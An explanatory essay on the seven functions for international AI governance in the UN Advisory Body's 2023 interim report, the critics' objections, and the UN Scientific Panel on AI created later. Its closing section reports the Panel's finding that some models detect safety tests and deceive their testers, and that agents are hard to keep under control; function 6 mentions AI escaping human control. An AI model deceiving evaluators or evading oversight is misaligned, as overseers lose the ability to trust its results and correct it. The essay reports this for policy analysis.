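# The Seven Functions for International AI Governance in the UN Advisory Body's 2023 Interim Report

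## What was the Advisory Body asked to do, and why did it propose functions before an institution?

The High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence was a group of 39 experts whom the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened on 26 October 2023 to recommend how countries might govern AI together. On 21 December, it published its preliminary conclusions in the *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023), subtitled *Governing AI for Humanity*. A final report, also titled *Governing AI for Humanity*, followed in September 2024. The interim report centres on seven functions, meaning tasks that international governance of AI should perform, from scientific assessment to compliance with rules. The Advisory Body did not say which institution should perform them. Some governments had already called for a new UN entity for AI, so the omission was deliberate. It came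 partly from the Advisory Body's mandate and partly from its method.

### Members and mandate

Guterres first proposed such a group in 2020 in his Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, a plan for the UN's work on digital technology. According to the UN's summary of that plan, *Providing Global Steerage on Artificial Intelligence*, the advisers' tasks would include building capacity and bringing in countries missing from global discussions of AI. In a May 2023 policy brief, the UN proposed this time that member states establish the body and that it meet regularly to compare national, regional and industry rules.

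Guterres eventually set up the Advisory Body himself. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, delivered on 18 July 2023 at the Council's first debate on AI, Guterres (2023) welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity. He named the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as models. "As a first step", he said, he was convening a board of advisers to report on the options by the end of the year.

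The UN received more than 2,000 nominations, and Guterres chose members from 33 countries. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's Secretary of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google. The UN's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) also lists executives from Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony, a minister from the United Arab Emirates, academics from China and Russia, a Franciscan friar who lectures in Rome, and Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy, was also a member. His office housed the small secretariat, which donors funded outside the regular UN budget.

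None of these people spoke for a government or an employer. They served in a personal capacity, and their job was to analyse and recommend. No state had to act on what they wrote. They did not even have to agree with each other: the UN AI Advisory Body described its text as a "majority consensus" that no member need endorse in every point. (The members affirmed "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", by which they presumably meant "not unanimous".)

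The terms of reference called for two reports. The first, due by 31 December 2023, was to give a high-level analysis of options for the international governance of AI. The second, due by 31 August 2024 and based on feedback to the first, could set out in detail the "functions, form, and timelines" of a new agency for AI. The members were therefore allowed but not required to propose a detailed plan for an agency, and no such plan was expected in the first report.

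The same text also required the Advisory Body to avoid duplicating existing forums, to use existing platforms, and to "fully respect current UN structures as well as national, regional, and industry prerogatives". The members were allowed to design an agency with a broad remit over AI, but these limits made that difficult, because such an agency would almost certainly overlap with something that a UN body, a government or a standards organisation already does. The mention of industry prerogatives is striking, given that the members went on to conclude that self-regulation by companies was not enough.

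### The "global governance deficit" and the five principles

The members based their case for action on what they called a "global governance deficit", a phrase they did not formally define. They argued that a small number of companies in an even smaller number of states develop AI and collect most of the rewards, while the harms fall unevenly across the world. Existing rules are mostly national and stop at borders. Many published principles use similar words (fairness, accountability, transparency), but states have not aligned how they put them into practice, and some prefer binding rules while others prefer voluntary ones. The members thought that in many jurisdictions this amounts to companies policing themselves. Many communities, above all in the Global South, have had little part in the discussion.

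The interim report contains little data to support this. The final report, the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), provided the numbers nine months later. It counted which countries had joined each of seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN, such as the AI principles of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the Bletchley Declaration from the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit. Seven countries were party to all of them and 118 to none. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group and none of the 29 in its Western group.

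The first of these figures deserves little weight because one of the seven initiatives was a statement by the Group of Seven, so at most seven countries could have joined them all. The 118 is more informative, but it measures signatures on mostly non-binding documents, and joining a declaration does not by itself give a country influence over AI companies.

In its 2024 feedback to the UN AI Advisory Body, the US government did not dispute that more countries should take part, but it argued that new UN mechanisms would be premature until there was a clearer understanding of where existing UN agencies fall short. David Kaye, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, accepted in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2024) that power over AI is concentrated, but could not see why the remedy should be interoperability, meaning rules that work together across borders.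 Varied national rules might suit individual countries better, even if companies find them inconvenient. Kaye was also puzzled that the Advisory Body's members had not considered competition law, the usual tool against concentrated economic power. Kaye has a point, since harmonised rules help with fragmentation but it is much less obvious that they spread power.

The Advisory Body set out five guiding principles for any new institution:

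1. Govern AI inclusively, by and for the benefit of all.
2. Govern it in the public interest, which requires binding norms as well as self-regulation.
3. Build AI governance in step with data governance, and promote data commons (pools of data that many users can share).
4. Make governance universal and networked, with states, companies, researchers and civil society adapting it together.
5. Anchor it in the UN Charter, international human rights law and other agreed commitments such as the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 development aims that UN members adopted for 2030.

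The principles are so general that they are hard to oppose but also hard to apply. Kaye gave the third as an example, because the members wanted to protect personal data and also to make data easier to use, but offered no way to choose when the two conflict. On the fifth principle, Kaye pointed out that the interim report doesn't mention the UN's own human rights office, which had already done significant work on AI. The UN AI Advisory Body nevertheless found that the fifth principle drew the strongest support in the 2024 consultations from governments, companies, academics and civil society alike.

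### Form follows function

The members described their approach as "form follows function", meaning they would settle what international AI governance has to do before asking what sort of organisation should do it. To work out the functions, they looked at institutions that already govern other technologies or cross-border risks and drew a lesson from nearly all of them.

| Institution | What it is | What the Advisory Body took from it |
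|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Assesses published climate research for governments | Building scientific consensus |
| ICAO | UN agency for civil aviation | Setting and updating global standards; monitoring |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | UN agency for telecommunications | Setting and updating global standards |
| International Maritime Organization (IMO) | UN agency for shipping | Setting and updating global standards |
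| IAEA | Promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons | Capacity building, mutual assurance and monitoring |
| CERN | European particle physics laboratory | Pooling research resources |
| International Labour Organization (ILO) | UN agency in which governments, employers and workers set labour standards | Engaging different kinds of stakeholder |
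| ICANN | Non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names | Engaging different kinds of stakeholder |
| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Intergovernmental body that sets standards against money-laundering | Helping commerce flow and dealing with systemic risk |
| Financial Stability Board (FSB) | Monitors risks to the global financial system | Helping commerce flow and dealing with systemic risk |
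| SWIFT | Messaging network that banks use for payments | Helping commerce flow and dealing with systemic risk |
| UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) | UN office for cooperation in space | No lesson stated |

The UN AI Advisory Body explained in a single sentence why it would not copy an existing institution: AI involves too wide a range of stakeholders, applications and contexts for an exact replica of any existing model to suit it. It did not show where each institution would fail. Guterres had been more specific in July, when he told the Security Council that powerful models were already widely available to the public, that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world leaving very little trace, and that private companies lead in AI to a degree with few parallels in other strategic technologies. Each of these is a problem for an agency modelled on the IAEA, which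 deals with states and tracks a physical substance, but much less of a problem for a body that only assesses research.

The US government agreed with the Advisory Body that AI is a general-purpose technology whose risks depend on where people use it, but argued that the work therefore belongs with existing specialised agencies. The Food and Agriculture Organization could look at AI and food security, for example, and the World Meteorological Organization at AI and weather forecasting. The Advisory Body's members thought this insufficient because someone has to coordinate across sectors. The disagreement is about how much of the risk arises in a particular use and how much comes from the underlying models, which are the same across sectors. A food agency is well placed to judge a crop-forecasting tool, but not whether a general model could help someone build a weapon.

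Alongside the review of institutions, the members surveyed research on AI governance and looked for gaps in nine current initiatives:

- China's interim measures for managing AI services
- the Council of Europe's draft convention on AI
- the EU's AI Act
- the G7's Hiroshima Process
- the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments
- the OECD's AI principles
- two industry-backed groups, the Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum, which the members counted as one (and misnamed the second)
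- the UK's AI Safety Summit
- US Executive Order 14110

This gap analysis fed into a table of 15 narrower tasks, or subfunctions. But the members printed no results for the individual initiatives, so a reader cannot check which gap led to which task. All nine initiatives also came from outside the UN, which left the Advisory Body open to the American objection about existing UN agencies. The final report partly addressed this with a map of UN documents that apply to AI.

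Starting with functions has two advantages. People who disagree about whether the world needs an AI agency may still agree that somebody should assess the science, and a list of tasks leaves open whether one institution, several, or a network should take them on. The members probably also had little chance of agreeing on more than functions, though they did not give this as a reason. The UN AI Advisory Body's slide deck on its work, *Governing AI for Humanity*, shows only one in-person meeting before publication, in New York on 7 and 8 December. Thirty-nine people from rival states and rival companies were unlikely to agree in that time on who should hold power over AI and who should pay for it.

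The drawback of proposing functions first is that nobody can judge whether a function is feasible without knowing who would perform it, with what powers and what budget. Kaye noted that the members listed the functions without indicating which were advisable now. The UN (2023) had also said in a funding document that the first report would provide options on "multilateral governance models", but the members put off exploring institutional forms until the next phase.

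The interim report was less neutral about institutions than its functions-first method implies. In explaining the fourth principle, the UN AI Advisory Body wrote that new coordination and supervisory functions were necessary and should go to "a new organizational structure". The headline of the UN's (2023) press release on publication day described the functions as tasks for "a potential institution on AI governance". At this stage, the members had not decided what form a new institution would take, but most seem to have expected one.

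### What an interim report could influence

An advisory body's interim report has no legal force in the UN system. States make commitments in texts they negotiate and adopt themselves, such as General Assembly resolutions, and expert reports inform those negotiations. This report was also a consultation paper. The members attached a list of questions, including what structure would best suit a new institution or set of institutions, and invited comments until 31 March 2024.

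The talks they had in mind were those on the Global Digital Compact. Guterres had proposed the Compact in an earlier report, *Our Common Agenda*, as an agreement on shared principles for an "open, free and secure digital future for all" (Security Council Report, 2023). It covers internet access, data and human rights online as well as AI, and is a political agreement rather than a treaty. Sweden and Zambia led the negotiations, and heads of state were to adopt the result at the Summit of the Future, a UN meeting in New York in September 2024. When Guterres launched the Advisory Body, he said its recommendations would feed into both the Compact and the summit (UN, *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*).

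The schedule gave the interim report more weight than its name suggests. Comments on it closed on 31 March 2024, and the first full draft of the UN's *Global Digital Compact* (2024) is dated the following day. The draft already contained an international scientific panel on AI that would report every six months, the same interval that the Advisory Body's members had suggested in December for scientific assessments. Such a specific match suggests that the drafters may have taken the interval from them, though it does not prove it.

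Not everyone liked the overlap. Global Partners Digital, a human rights group, asked negotiators in its *GPD submission to GDC zero draft* (2024) not to pre-empt the Advisory Body while it was still consulting. It also wanted the UN to assess the human rights impact of any new governance body before creating it. The US government worried that the Advisory Body would influence the negotiations, and asked its members to make clear that their final report was expert analysis and not a recommendation for action in UN negotiations.

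The final report appeared on 19 September 2024. World leaders adopted the Compact three days later, after negotiations that had begun in the spring, according to the timeline on the UN's *Global Digital Compact* page. That left too little time for the final report to change much, so any influence the Advisory Body had on the Compact's wording probably came through the interim report and the consultations that followed it.

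## What would each of the seven functions do?

The seven functions range from writing reports about AI to enforcing rules on it. The UN AI Advisory Body described each in a few paragraphs, usually named existing bodies as models, and referred to a table of 15 subfunctions. The version of that table below shows which function each subfunction falls under and how long the Advisory Body thought it might take to set up.

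| No. | Subfunction | What it involves | Function | Time to set up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scientific assessment | Public review of AI policies at least every six months | 1 | 6–12 months |
| 2 | Horizon scanning | Report on risks that cross borders | 1 | 6–12 months |
| 3 | Risk classification | Rating existing and upcoming models, from "untenable" to low or no risk | 1 | 6–12 months |
| 4 | Access to benefits | Fair access to AI, in support of the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) | 4 | 12–24 months |
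| 5 | Capacity building | Helping states build AI, AI businesses and the skills to govern both | 4 | 12–24 months |
| 6 | Joint R&D | Shared research for people without AI tools or expertise | 5 | 12–24 months |
| 7 | Inclusive participation | A part in governance for all regions and stakeholder groups | 2 | 6–12 months |
| 8 | Convening and learning | Regular meetings on policy, shared vocabulary | 2 | 6–12 months |
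| 9 | International coordination | Less conflict and more cooperation between existing bodies | 2 | 6–12 months |
| 10 | Policy harmonisation | Aligning laws, norms and standards | 2 | 12–24 months |
| 11 | Standard setting | Global consensus on standards for AI use | 3 and 4 | 12–24 months |
| 12 | Norm elaboration | Negotiating binding or non-binding agreements | 7 | 24–36 months |
| 13 | Enforcement | Mutual reassurance, information sharing, dispute resolution, liability | 6 | Over 36 months |
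| 14 | Stabilisation and response | Emergency capacity, including off-switches | 6 | Over 36 months |
| 15 | Monitoring and verification | Checking that AI systems comply with international law | 7 | Over 36 months |

The members did not explain how they chose these times or when the periods would start. If they started at publication in December 2023, six of the subfunctions could have existed by the end of 2024, and the last three no earlier than December 2026.

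### Assessment, interoperability and standards

Function 1 is to assess regularly where AI is heading and how it will affect society. The UN AI Advisory Body modeled this function on the IPCC. Independent experts would compile the evidence for governments about every six months. They would need agreements with companies to get access to information, since outside researchers often cannot examine commercial models and datasets. The Advisory Body also wanted an observatory to coordinate research on AI's effects on work, education, public health and security.

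The table fits this badly. The members described "scientific assessment" as a review of international, regional and national AI policies. Such a review would be useful, but it is a job for lawyers and policy analysts, and it would not tell a government what AI systems can do. It is also odd to list risk classification among the quickest tasks. The experts would need access to upcoming models before release to rate them, and an "untenable" rating would put heavy pressure on a company to drop a product.

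Function 2 is to make different countries' rules work together and to ground them in international norms. UN member states would endorse a Global AI Governance Framework, and UN agencies such as UNESCO (education, science and culture) and the ITU would help align regulation. A coordinating body could collect good practices and help countries learn from each other. The Interim Report gives the example of human rights impact assessments, in which developers work out how a system could affect people's rights. It names no model for the coordinating body. It acknowledges that the framework might need an international agreement, which is hard to reconcile with setting up three of the function's four subfunctions within a year.

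Function 3 is to develop and harmonise standards for safety and risk management. Several organisations were already writing AI standards in 2023, but without coordinating with each other. The UN AI Advisory Body suggested linking the new AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced AI models, so that developers don't face a different test in every country. It also wanted standards for measuring how much electricity and water AI consumes. The members named no institution as a model for this function either, though they had earlier cited the UN agencies for aviation, shipping and telecommunications as examples of global standard-setters.

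They also sensibly warned against putting technical compatibility ahead of everything else. Two countries can agree on how to measure the error rate of a facial recognition system and still disagree about whether the police should use it.

### Enabling use and sharing resources

Functions 4 and 5 are about benefits. Function 4 covers the legal and commercial arrangements that developers and users need, especially in the Global South: standards for labelling data, protocols for testing products across borders, rules on liability, and ways to settle disputes. It also includes training public officials. The UN AI Advisory Body pointed to lessons from SWIFT, the payments messaging network, and the Financial Action Task Force, the anti-money-laundering body, without saying what the lessons were. One is probably that common rules can spread without a treaty, as it said of the Task Force in its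 final report.

Function 5 is to pool data, computing power and talent so that academics, charities and social entrepreneurs can build their own AI models for the SDGs. The precedents are large scientific collaborations: CERN for particle physics, the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion reactor project. The members also cited the IAEA for spreading peaceful nuclear technology. Companies could publicly promise to use AI for good, as businesses do under the voluntary UN Global Compact.

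The line between functions 4 and 5 is blurry. The interim report puts "access to benefits" and "capacity building" under function 4, though both read like descriptions of function 5. That leaves only joint research under function 5.

The interim report gives no figures for what sharing resources on this scale would cost. Kaye liked the idea of sharing but asked whether governments would have to order companies to share or only encourage them, and how anyone would enforce this across borders. In the final report, the UN AI Advisory Body chose encouragement. It proposed a global fund and estimated the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including in-kind contributions from companies. The upper figure was less than 1% of estimated private investment in AI in 2023.

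But the precedent it cited is discouraging. The Joint SDG Fund, which pays for UN development work in individual countries, raised $57.7 million from about 16 donors in 2023. The private sector had given the fund $83,155 in total since 2017.

### Emergencies and compliance

Function 6 is to monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency responses. The UN AI Advisory Body was concerned about easier access to weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, bots that damage markets, and AI that escapes human control. It proposed a "techno-prudential" model based on macroprudential policy, in which central banks and regulators protect the stability of the whole financial system, not only individual banks. Its examples for reporting were the IAEA, through which states reassure each other about nuclear safety and security, and the World Health Organization's disease surveillance.

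The members assigned two subfunctions to this function, enforcement and emergency response. Incident reporting is in the function's title but has no line of its own in the table. The nearest item is "information sharing mechanisms", listed under enforcement with a timeframe of more than three years. It is not obvious why countries would need that long to start sharing information about AI accidents. In the diagram that summarises the functions, the members called this one "Reporting and peer review", which sounds much milder than emergency response with off-switches.

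Function 7 is compliance and accountability. The members wrote only that they "cannot rule out" a need for binding global rules and enforcement, and that non-binding norms might work alone or alongside them. The UN press release went further and listed "developing binding accountability norms" among the functions.

The Advisory Body's models for function 7 differ a lot in strength. In the Universal Periodic Review, governments examine each other's human rights records and make recommendations that the state under review may decline. The World Trade Organization's dispute system can authorise a country that wins a case to retaliate against the loser's trade. For monitoring and verification, the most intrusive task on the list, the members cited the Universal Periodic Review and countries' reporting on the Sustainable Development Goals, neither of which involves inspectors. They cited the IAEA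 under functions 5 and 6, but not for its inspections.

Enforcement seems to be in the wrong place. The interim report discusses it under function 7 but lists the subfunction of that name under function 6. The table partly explains this placement, because the "enforcement" it describes is mostly mutual reassurance and information sharing, with no mention of penalties. The description also includes dispute resolution, which the report discusses under functions 4 and 7, and liability, which it discusses under function 4. A government with a complaint about another country's AI company could therefore look to function 4, 6 or 7.

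The members said little about who would make these decisions. They gave almost every group a role. International organisations, governments and the private sector would bear "primary responsibility" at the global level, while civil society and scientists would supply evidence and hold the others to account. The members promised to work out the division of responsibilities in the next phase. They also said that any global institution must be transparent and avoid conflicts of interest, but proposed no voting rules, budget or appeals process.

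### What "institutional hardness" means

The UN AI Advisory Body arranged the functions on a scale of "institutional hardness", with assessment at the bottom and compliance at the top. Kaye pointed out that the body never defined the term. Kaye took it to mean a progression from soft law to hard law. Scholars of international law usually judge hardness by how binding an obligation is, how precise it is, and how much power states give a third party to interpret and apply it.

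On that reading, each step up the scale tends to cost a state more of its freedom of action:

- **Assessment (1):** a government can ignore a report.
- **Interoperability (2):** it has to explain its rules to others, but can still legislate as it likes.
- **Standards (3):** its companies may have to meet them to sell abroad, whatever domestic law requires.
- **Enabling use (4):** common rules on liability and data exchange would change what its own courts and privacy regulators do.
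- **Shared resources (5):** it gives up money, data or computing time.
- **Monitoring and emergencies (6):** it has to admit failures to rivals, and perhaps reveal how it detected them.
- **Compliance (7):** it is no longer the only judge of whether it has kept its promises.

Function 5 doesn't really fit, because contributing to a research pool can be expensive but restricts a government less than common liability rules do. The members may have been thinking of CERN, which has a treaty and a permanent budget, though they did not say so.

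The timeframes follow the scale only loosely. Negotiating norms is part of function 7 but comes before both parts of function 6. That order makes sense because inspectors need rules to inspect against. Respondents to the 2024 consultation also told the UN AI Advisory Body that treaty obligations would have to come before institutions for monitoring and enforcement, and that nobody had yet made the case for such institutions.

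### An invented example: a cyberattack across four countries

In a hypothetical case, a company in country A sells access to an AI model that is good at finding flaws in software. Criminals rent servers in country B, use the model from there, and shut down the water supply of a city in country C. Waterworks in country D use the same control software.

If all seven functions existed, the soft ones would provide most of the early measures. Experts would have warned in a horizon-scanning report (function 1) that models could now attack industrial systems, and would have rated this model as high-risk. Regulators in A and C would use the same definition of a serious incident (function 2). The company would have run a standard test for hacking ability before release, and C would recognise the result (function 3). Officials in C would have been trained to act on the warning, and the city would know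 whether it could claim damages from a company in A (function 4). Shared computing power (function 5) would matter least during the incident, though it might let researchers in C study the model themselves.

Once the attack begins, C reports it to a central body. That body alerts D within hours, and D disconnects its waterworks. The company cuts off the criminals' accounts, and B shuts down the servers (function 6). Afterwards, inspectors check whether the company ran the test and whether A supervised it as an agreement required (function 7).

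Without functions 6 and 7, the response would stop at the first report, because C has no duty to tell anyone and may prefer to keep quiet about its weak waterworks. D might not learn of the flaw until its own water supply fails. B can delay acting on the servers. The company can say it followed the standard, and nobody outside A has the right to check. Police forces and national cybersecurity agencies already cooperate across borders and would fill part of this gap, but mostly between countries on good terms.

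Even the hard functions have limits here. An off-switch works if the company runs the model on its own machines. If the criminals had downloaded a copy, neither the company nor the UN could switch it off, and the response would depend on finding the servers running it. The interim report doesn't discuss this, although it proposes both off-switches and the sharing of open-source models.

### Objections to the list

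Some critics questioned the purpose of functions 2 and 3. Kaye doubted that interoperability was a remedy for concentrated power and asked what it achieves beyond predictability for multinational companies. Hildegunn Kyvik Nordås (2024) of the Council on Economic Policies, a think tank, was more sympathetic to the aim but doubted that the advisory body's members knew what it involved. In *Governing AI for Humanity: Thoughts on the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, Nordås observed that interoperability seems to be proposed whenever countries cannot agree on standards, and asked for a proper study of what it means in practice.

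In its final report, the UN AI Advisory Body argued that common approaches would discourage countries from competing to have the weakest rules and help them deal with incidents whose causes lie in several jurisdictions. Small businesses in developing countries had also complained in the consultations that inconsistent standards raised their costs. This partly answers Kaye's question, since the benefits would not all go to multinationals. But a national legislator would still have to work out which local rules are worth giving up.

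Nordås also thought that the members should first have listed the new problems that AI raises, then checked which ones existing institutions could handle, and only then proposed new bodies for the rest. Nordås thought the World Intellectual Property Organization, for instance, was probably best placed to coordinate on copyright, and the World Trade Organization on data flows across borders, although the WTO had been unable to make progress there. For now, Nordås advised, specialised UN agencies should each work out rules for the uses of AI in their own fields. This advice was based partly on the view that artificial general intelligence, AI that can teach itself tasks beyond its training, was most likely decades away. That forecast looks much less reliable at the end of 2026, which weakens the advice, because a system that can do almost anything would not fall within any single agency's field.

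The final report partly provided the mapping that Nordås wanted. The UN AI Advisory Body listed 27 UN-related instruments that may apply to AI, 23 of them binding, and another 29 documents specifically about AI, none of them binding. It concluded that many UN bodies work on AI but none covers it comprehensively. The list shows there is plenty of law to interpret, but it does not explain what that law already covers for each problem, which was the harder part of the request.

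Nordås also disputed a premise behind functions 4 and 5. The members had stated as fact that AI's benefits were going largely to a handful of states, companies and individuals. Nordås called this premature, arguing that developing a new technology may take a very large company or a rich government, but the gains spread as people use it, and that early studies found AI at work helped the least experienced workers most. In the final report, the members wrote instead that widening digital divides "could limit" the benefits to a handful. They did not say whether this criticism had prompted the change.

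Other objections were about things missing from the list. The two critics' main complaints, and what the UN AI Advisory Body did about them in the final report, were:

| Objection | Critic | Response in the final report |
|---|---|---|
| No use of competition law against concentrated power | Kaye | A possible workshop topic, but antitrust remains a national and regional matter |
| No mention of the UN human rights office | Kaye | Named as a source of staff and expertise for the UN's work on AI |
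| No mention of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which set out what states and companies should do about harms by business | Kaye | One sentence, citing them as relevant experience |
| Little on AI's environmental costs | Kaye | Noted that few agreed standards cover energy use |
| Unclear position on open-source AI | Nordås | A two-page discussion that treats openness as a matter of degree and passes the details to a scientific panel |

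Kaye slightly overstated the point by saying that environmental impact first appeared under function 3. Under function 1, the members had also asked for standards to measure it, and they had mentioned AI's energy and water use in a case study on climate change. But Kaye was right that they did not weigh this impact against the growth in computing that function 5 would encourage.

Kaye also wanted the members to test their functions on a specific harm, such as election disinformation, by identifying the relevant international law and who could apply it. The final report's passage on disinformation recommends deepfake detection, fast removal of deceptive content and safeguards against censorship, but does not work out the legal basis or assign the tasks to particular functions.

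Kaye asked that civil society groups, academics and technical experts be accredited participants in the new bodies, not just consulted, and that they be able to chair them. The UN AI Advisory Body proposed a policy dialogue in which they would have a portion of each session to provide "expertise and inputs" after governments had presented their national approaches.

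## Can a panel like the IPCC assess AI?

Of the seven functions, scientific assessment had the most obvious model, the IPCC. The Advisory Body wanted something similar for AI, and within two years the UN had a panel of experts assessing it. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) observed that both critics and supporters were quick to call the panel an "IPCC for AI". The nickname is only partly accurate, because governments have much less say over the new panel than over the IPCC.

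### How the IPCC works

The IPCC assesses published research on climate change and does none of its own. Teams of scientists, whom it does not pay, read this research and write long reports on what the evidence supports and how confident they are in it. Other experts and governments comment on the drafts. Delegates from the member governments then go through the short summary for policymakers line by line, with the authors in the room, until they agree on the wording. The authors can refuse a change that the underlying report does not support.

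Tony Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), described this as a division of labour. Governments help choose the questions, review drafts and approve summaries, while experts remain responsible for the evidence and conclusions. A plenary of all member states also sets the rules of procedure, including those on conflicts of interest. This process takes six to seven years for each IPCC assessment cycle, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. But a government that has approved a summary cannot easily dismiss it later as somebody else's opinion.

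The Advisory Body wanted an AI panel to report every six months, which would mean at least a dozen reports during one IPCC cycle. The proposed agreements with companies on access to information also departed from the IPCC's practice of relying mainly on published work that anyone can check.

Both changes make sense for AI, since a paper about a model may be out of date before a journal prints it. But six months leaves little time for outside review and almost none for line-by-line negotiation among nearly 200 governments. And if the experts rely on confidential data, readers have to trust their conclusions without being able to check the evidence.

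The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, thought that any single body would face trade-offs. Requiring peer-reviewed research excludes the most current information, which companies hold, and including more people makes an assessment slower and less clear. It recommended several parallel assessments. The UN would run the one in which governments were deeply involved, as they are in the IPCC, because their involvement could give scientific conclusions political legitimacy.

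### Was AI science ready for a panel?

The case for a panel rests mostly on unequal access to information. In its final report, the UN AI Advisory Body pointed out that companies with expensive AI labs know far more about the technology than everyone else, and argued that countries could close the gap more cheaply together than separately. It also thought the UN could offer researchers from rival countries and companies a "safe harbour" in which to exchange information. The case is strongest for countries with no AI institute of their own, which would otherwise depend on what companies or richer governments chose to tell them.

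The US government rejected the comparison with climate science in its 2024 feedback to the Advisory Body. It argued that the IPCC could build on existing evidence and a degree of scientific consensus, but that AI science had neither, so a panel on AI would reflect its members' intuitions. If that is right, the UN's name would give those intuitions more authority than they deserve.

The history of climate science supports this only in part. When governments set up the IPCC in 1988, physicists had understood the basic greenhouse effect for a century, and scientists had been measuring carbon dioxide in the air continuously for thirty years. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI that reliably predicts which skills the next model will have. But in 1988 scientists did not yet agree that they could see human influence in the temperature record. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, estimated that unequivocal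 detection would take a decade or more. Much of the consensus that the US government had in mind formed after 1988, partly through the panel's work.

A lack of consensus is therefore a poor reason not to have a panel. The worry about intuitions is more serious, and we can now check it against what a real panel has written.

### What the General Assembly created

In its final report, the Advisory Body turned function 1 into a fairly concrete proposal. Besides the IPCC, it cited the UN committee that has reviewed research on atomic radiation since the 1950s. The UN General Assembly adopted most of the proposal in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel).

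| | Advisory Body's proposal (2024) | Resolution 79/325 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 30–50, in a personal capacity | 40, in a personal capacity, for three years |
| Main output | Annual report on capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties | Annual summary report, "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" |
| Digests | Quarterly, on AI for the SDGs | None required |
| Urgent topics | Ad hoc reports on new risks or gaps in governance | Thematic briefs when the Panel thinks them necessary |
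| Support | A new UN office for AI, with help from UN agencies | Existing UN staff and budgets, plus voluntary donations |

The resolution replaces the six-monthly schedule of 2023 with an opportunity for the co-chairs to update the General Assembly up to twice a year, and it omits the agreements with companies. The Panel's job is to analyse "existing research", and it has no right to see information that companies keep private. States also limited its work to the non-military domain, a large exclusion for a body meant to assess the risks of AI.

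The appointment rules are stricter than those for the Advisory Body, whose members Guterres chose. The Secretary-General must hold an open call with published criteria and recommend 40 people for the General Assembly to appoint. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when nominated, and members must continue to do so. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

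The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, but the appointments were more contentious. On 12 February 2026, states approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the South Centre (2026), a think tank of developing countries. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not record a vote, so the overwhelming margin is weaker evidence of universal support than it first appears.

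The members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. They elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The members' terms run until early 2029. But the Panel may have only about two years to show that it is useful, because the General Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact in its 2027–28 session and may then decide whether to continue the Panel.

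### The preliminary report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, less than four months after its first meeting. The members had met in person once, for three days, and online more than 60 times. They covered seven domains:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
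- security and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- governance and reliability

The Panel's central finding is that AI is improving faster than anyone can measure or govern it. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Some models can detect tests, and some deceive their testers. The Panel called this an "evidence dilemma" because governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late.

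It raised particular concern about AI agents, systems that plan and act towards goals with little supervision. It found no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous agents. It also reported that a few companies in a few countries build nearly all the leading models. The United States hosted 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China hosted 15%.

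The members were positive about AI's benefits but stressed that these depend on certain conditions. In India, AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and it prevented blindness because a network of clinics could already treat the patients. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Türkiye, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on mathematics exercises than those without AI, but did worse in later testing. A version that gave hints and guided pupils through each step raised practice scores by 127% and reduced the harm to later test results.

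The Panel handled disagreement with a disclaimer that the text represents a "broad consensus" and that no member need endorse every point. The disclaimer repeats the Advisory Body's mistaken reference to "unilateral" agreement. The Panel recorded no dissents, so a reader cannot tell which points some members rejected.

The second was to present conflicting studies side by side. For example, forecasts of AI's economic effect ranged from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output with sharply falling wages. The Panel said it could not yet draw confident conclusions about the economy, jobs, AI-assisted biological weapons, environmental harm or whether governance measures work.

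The members mostly did this well, but they sometimes explained a disagreement too quickly. They cited a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, and near-zero effects in Danish data, as evidence that AI's effects vary with institutions. That may be true, but the American figure covers only one age group in one set of jobs, and different methods could explain some of the gap.

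### Did the members rely on intuition?

The American objection does not hold for most of the preliminary report. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cited nearly 400 sources, and findings such as the concentration of computing power or the poor performance of models in most languages are measurements. The members usually said when evidence was thin, as a panel in a young field should.

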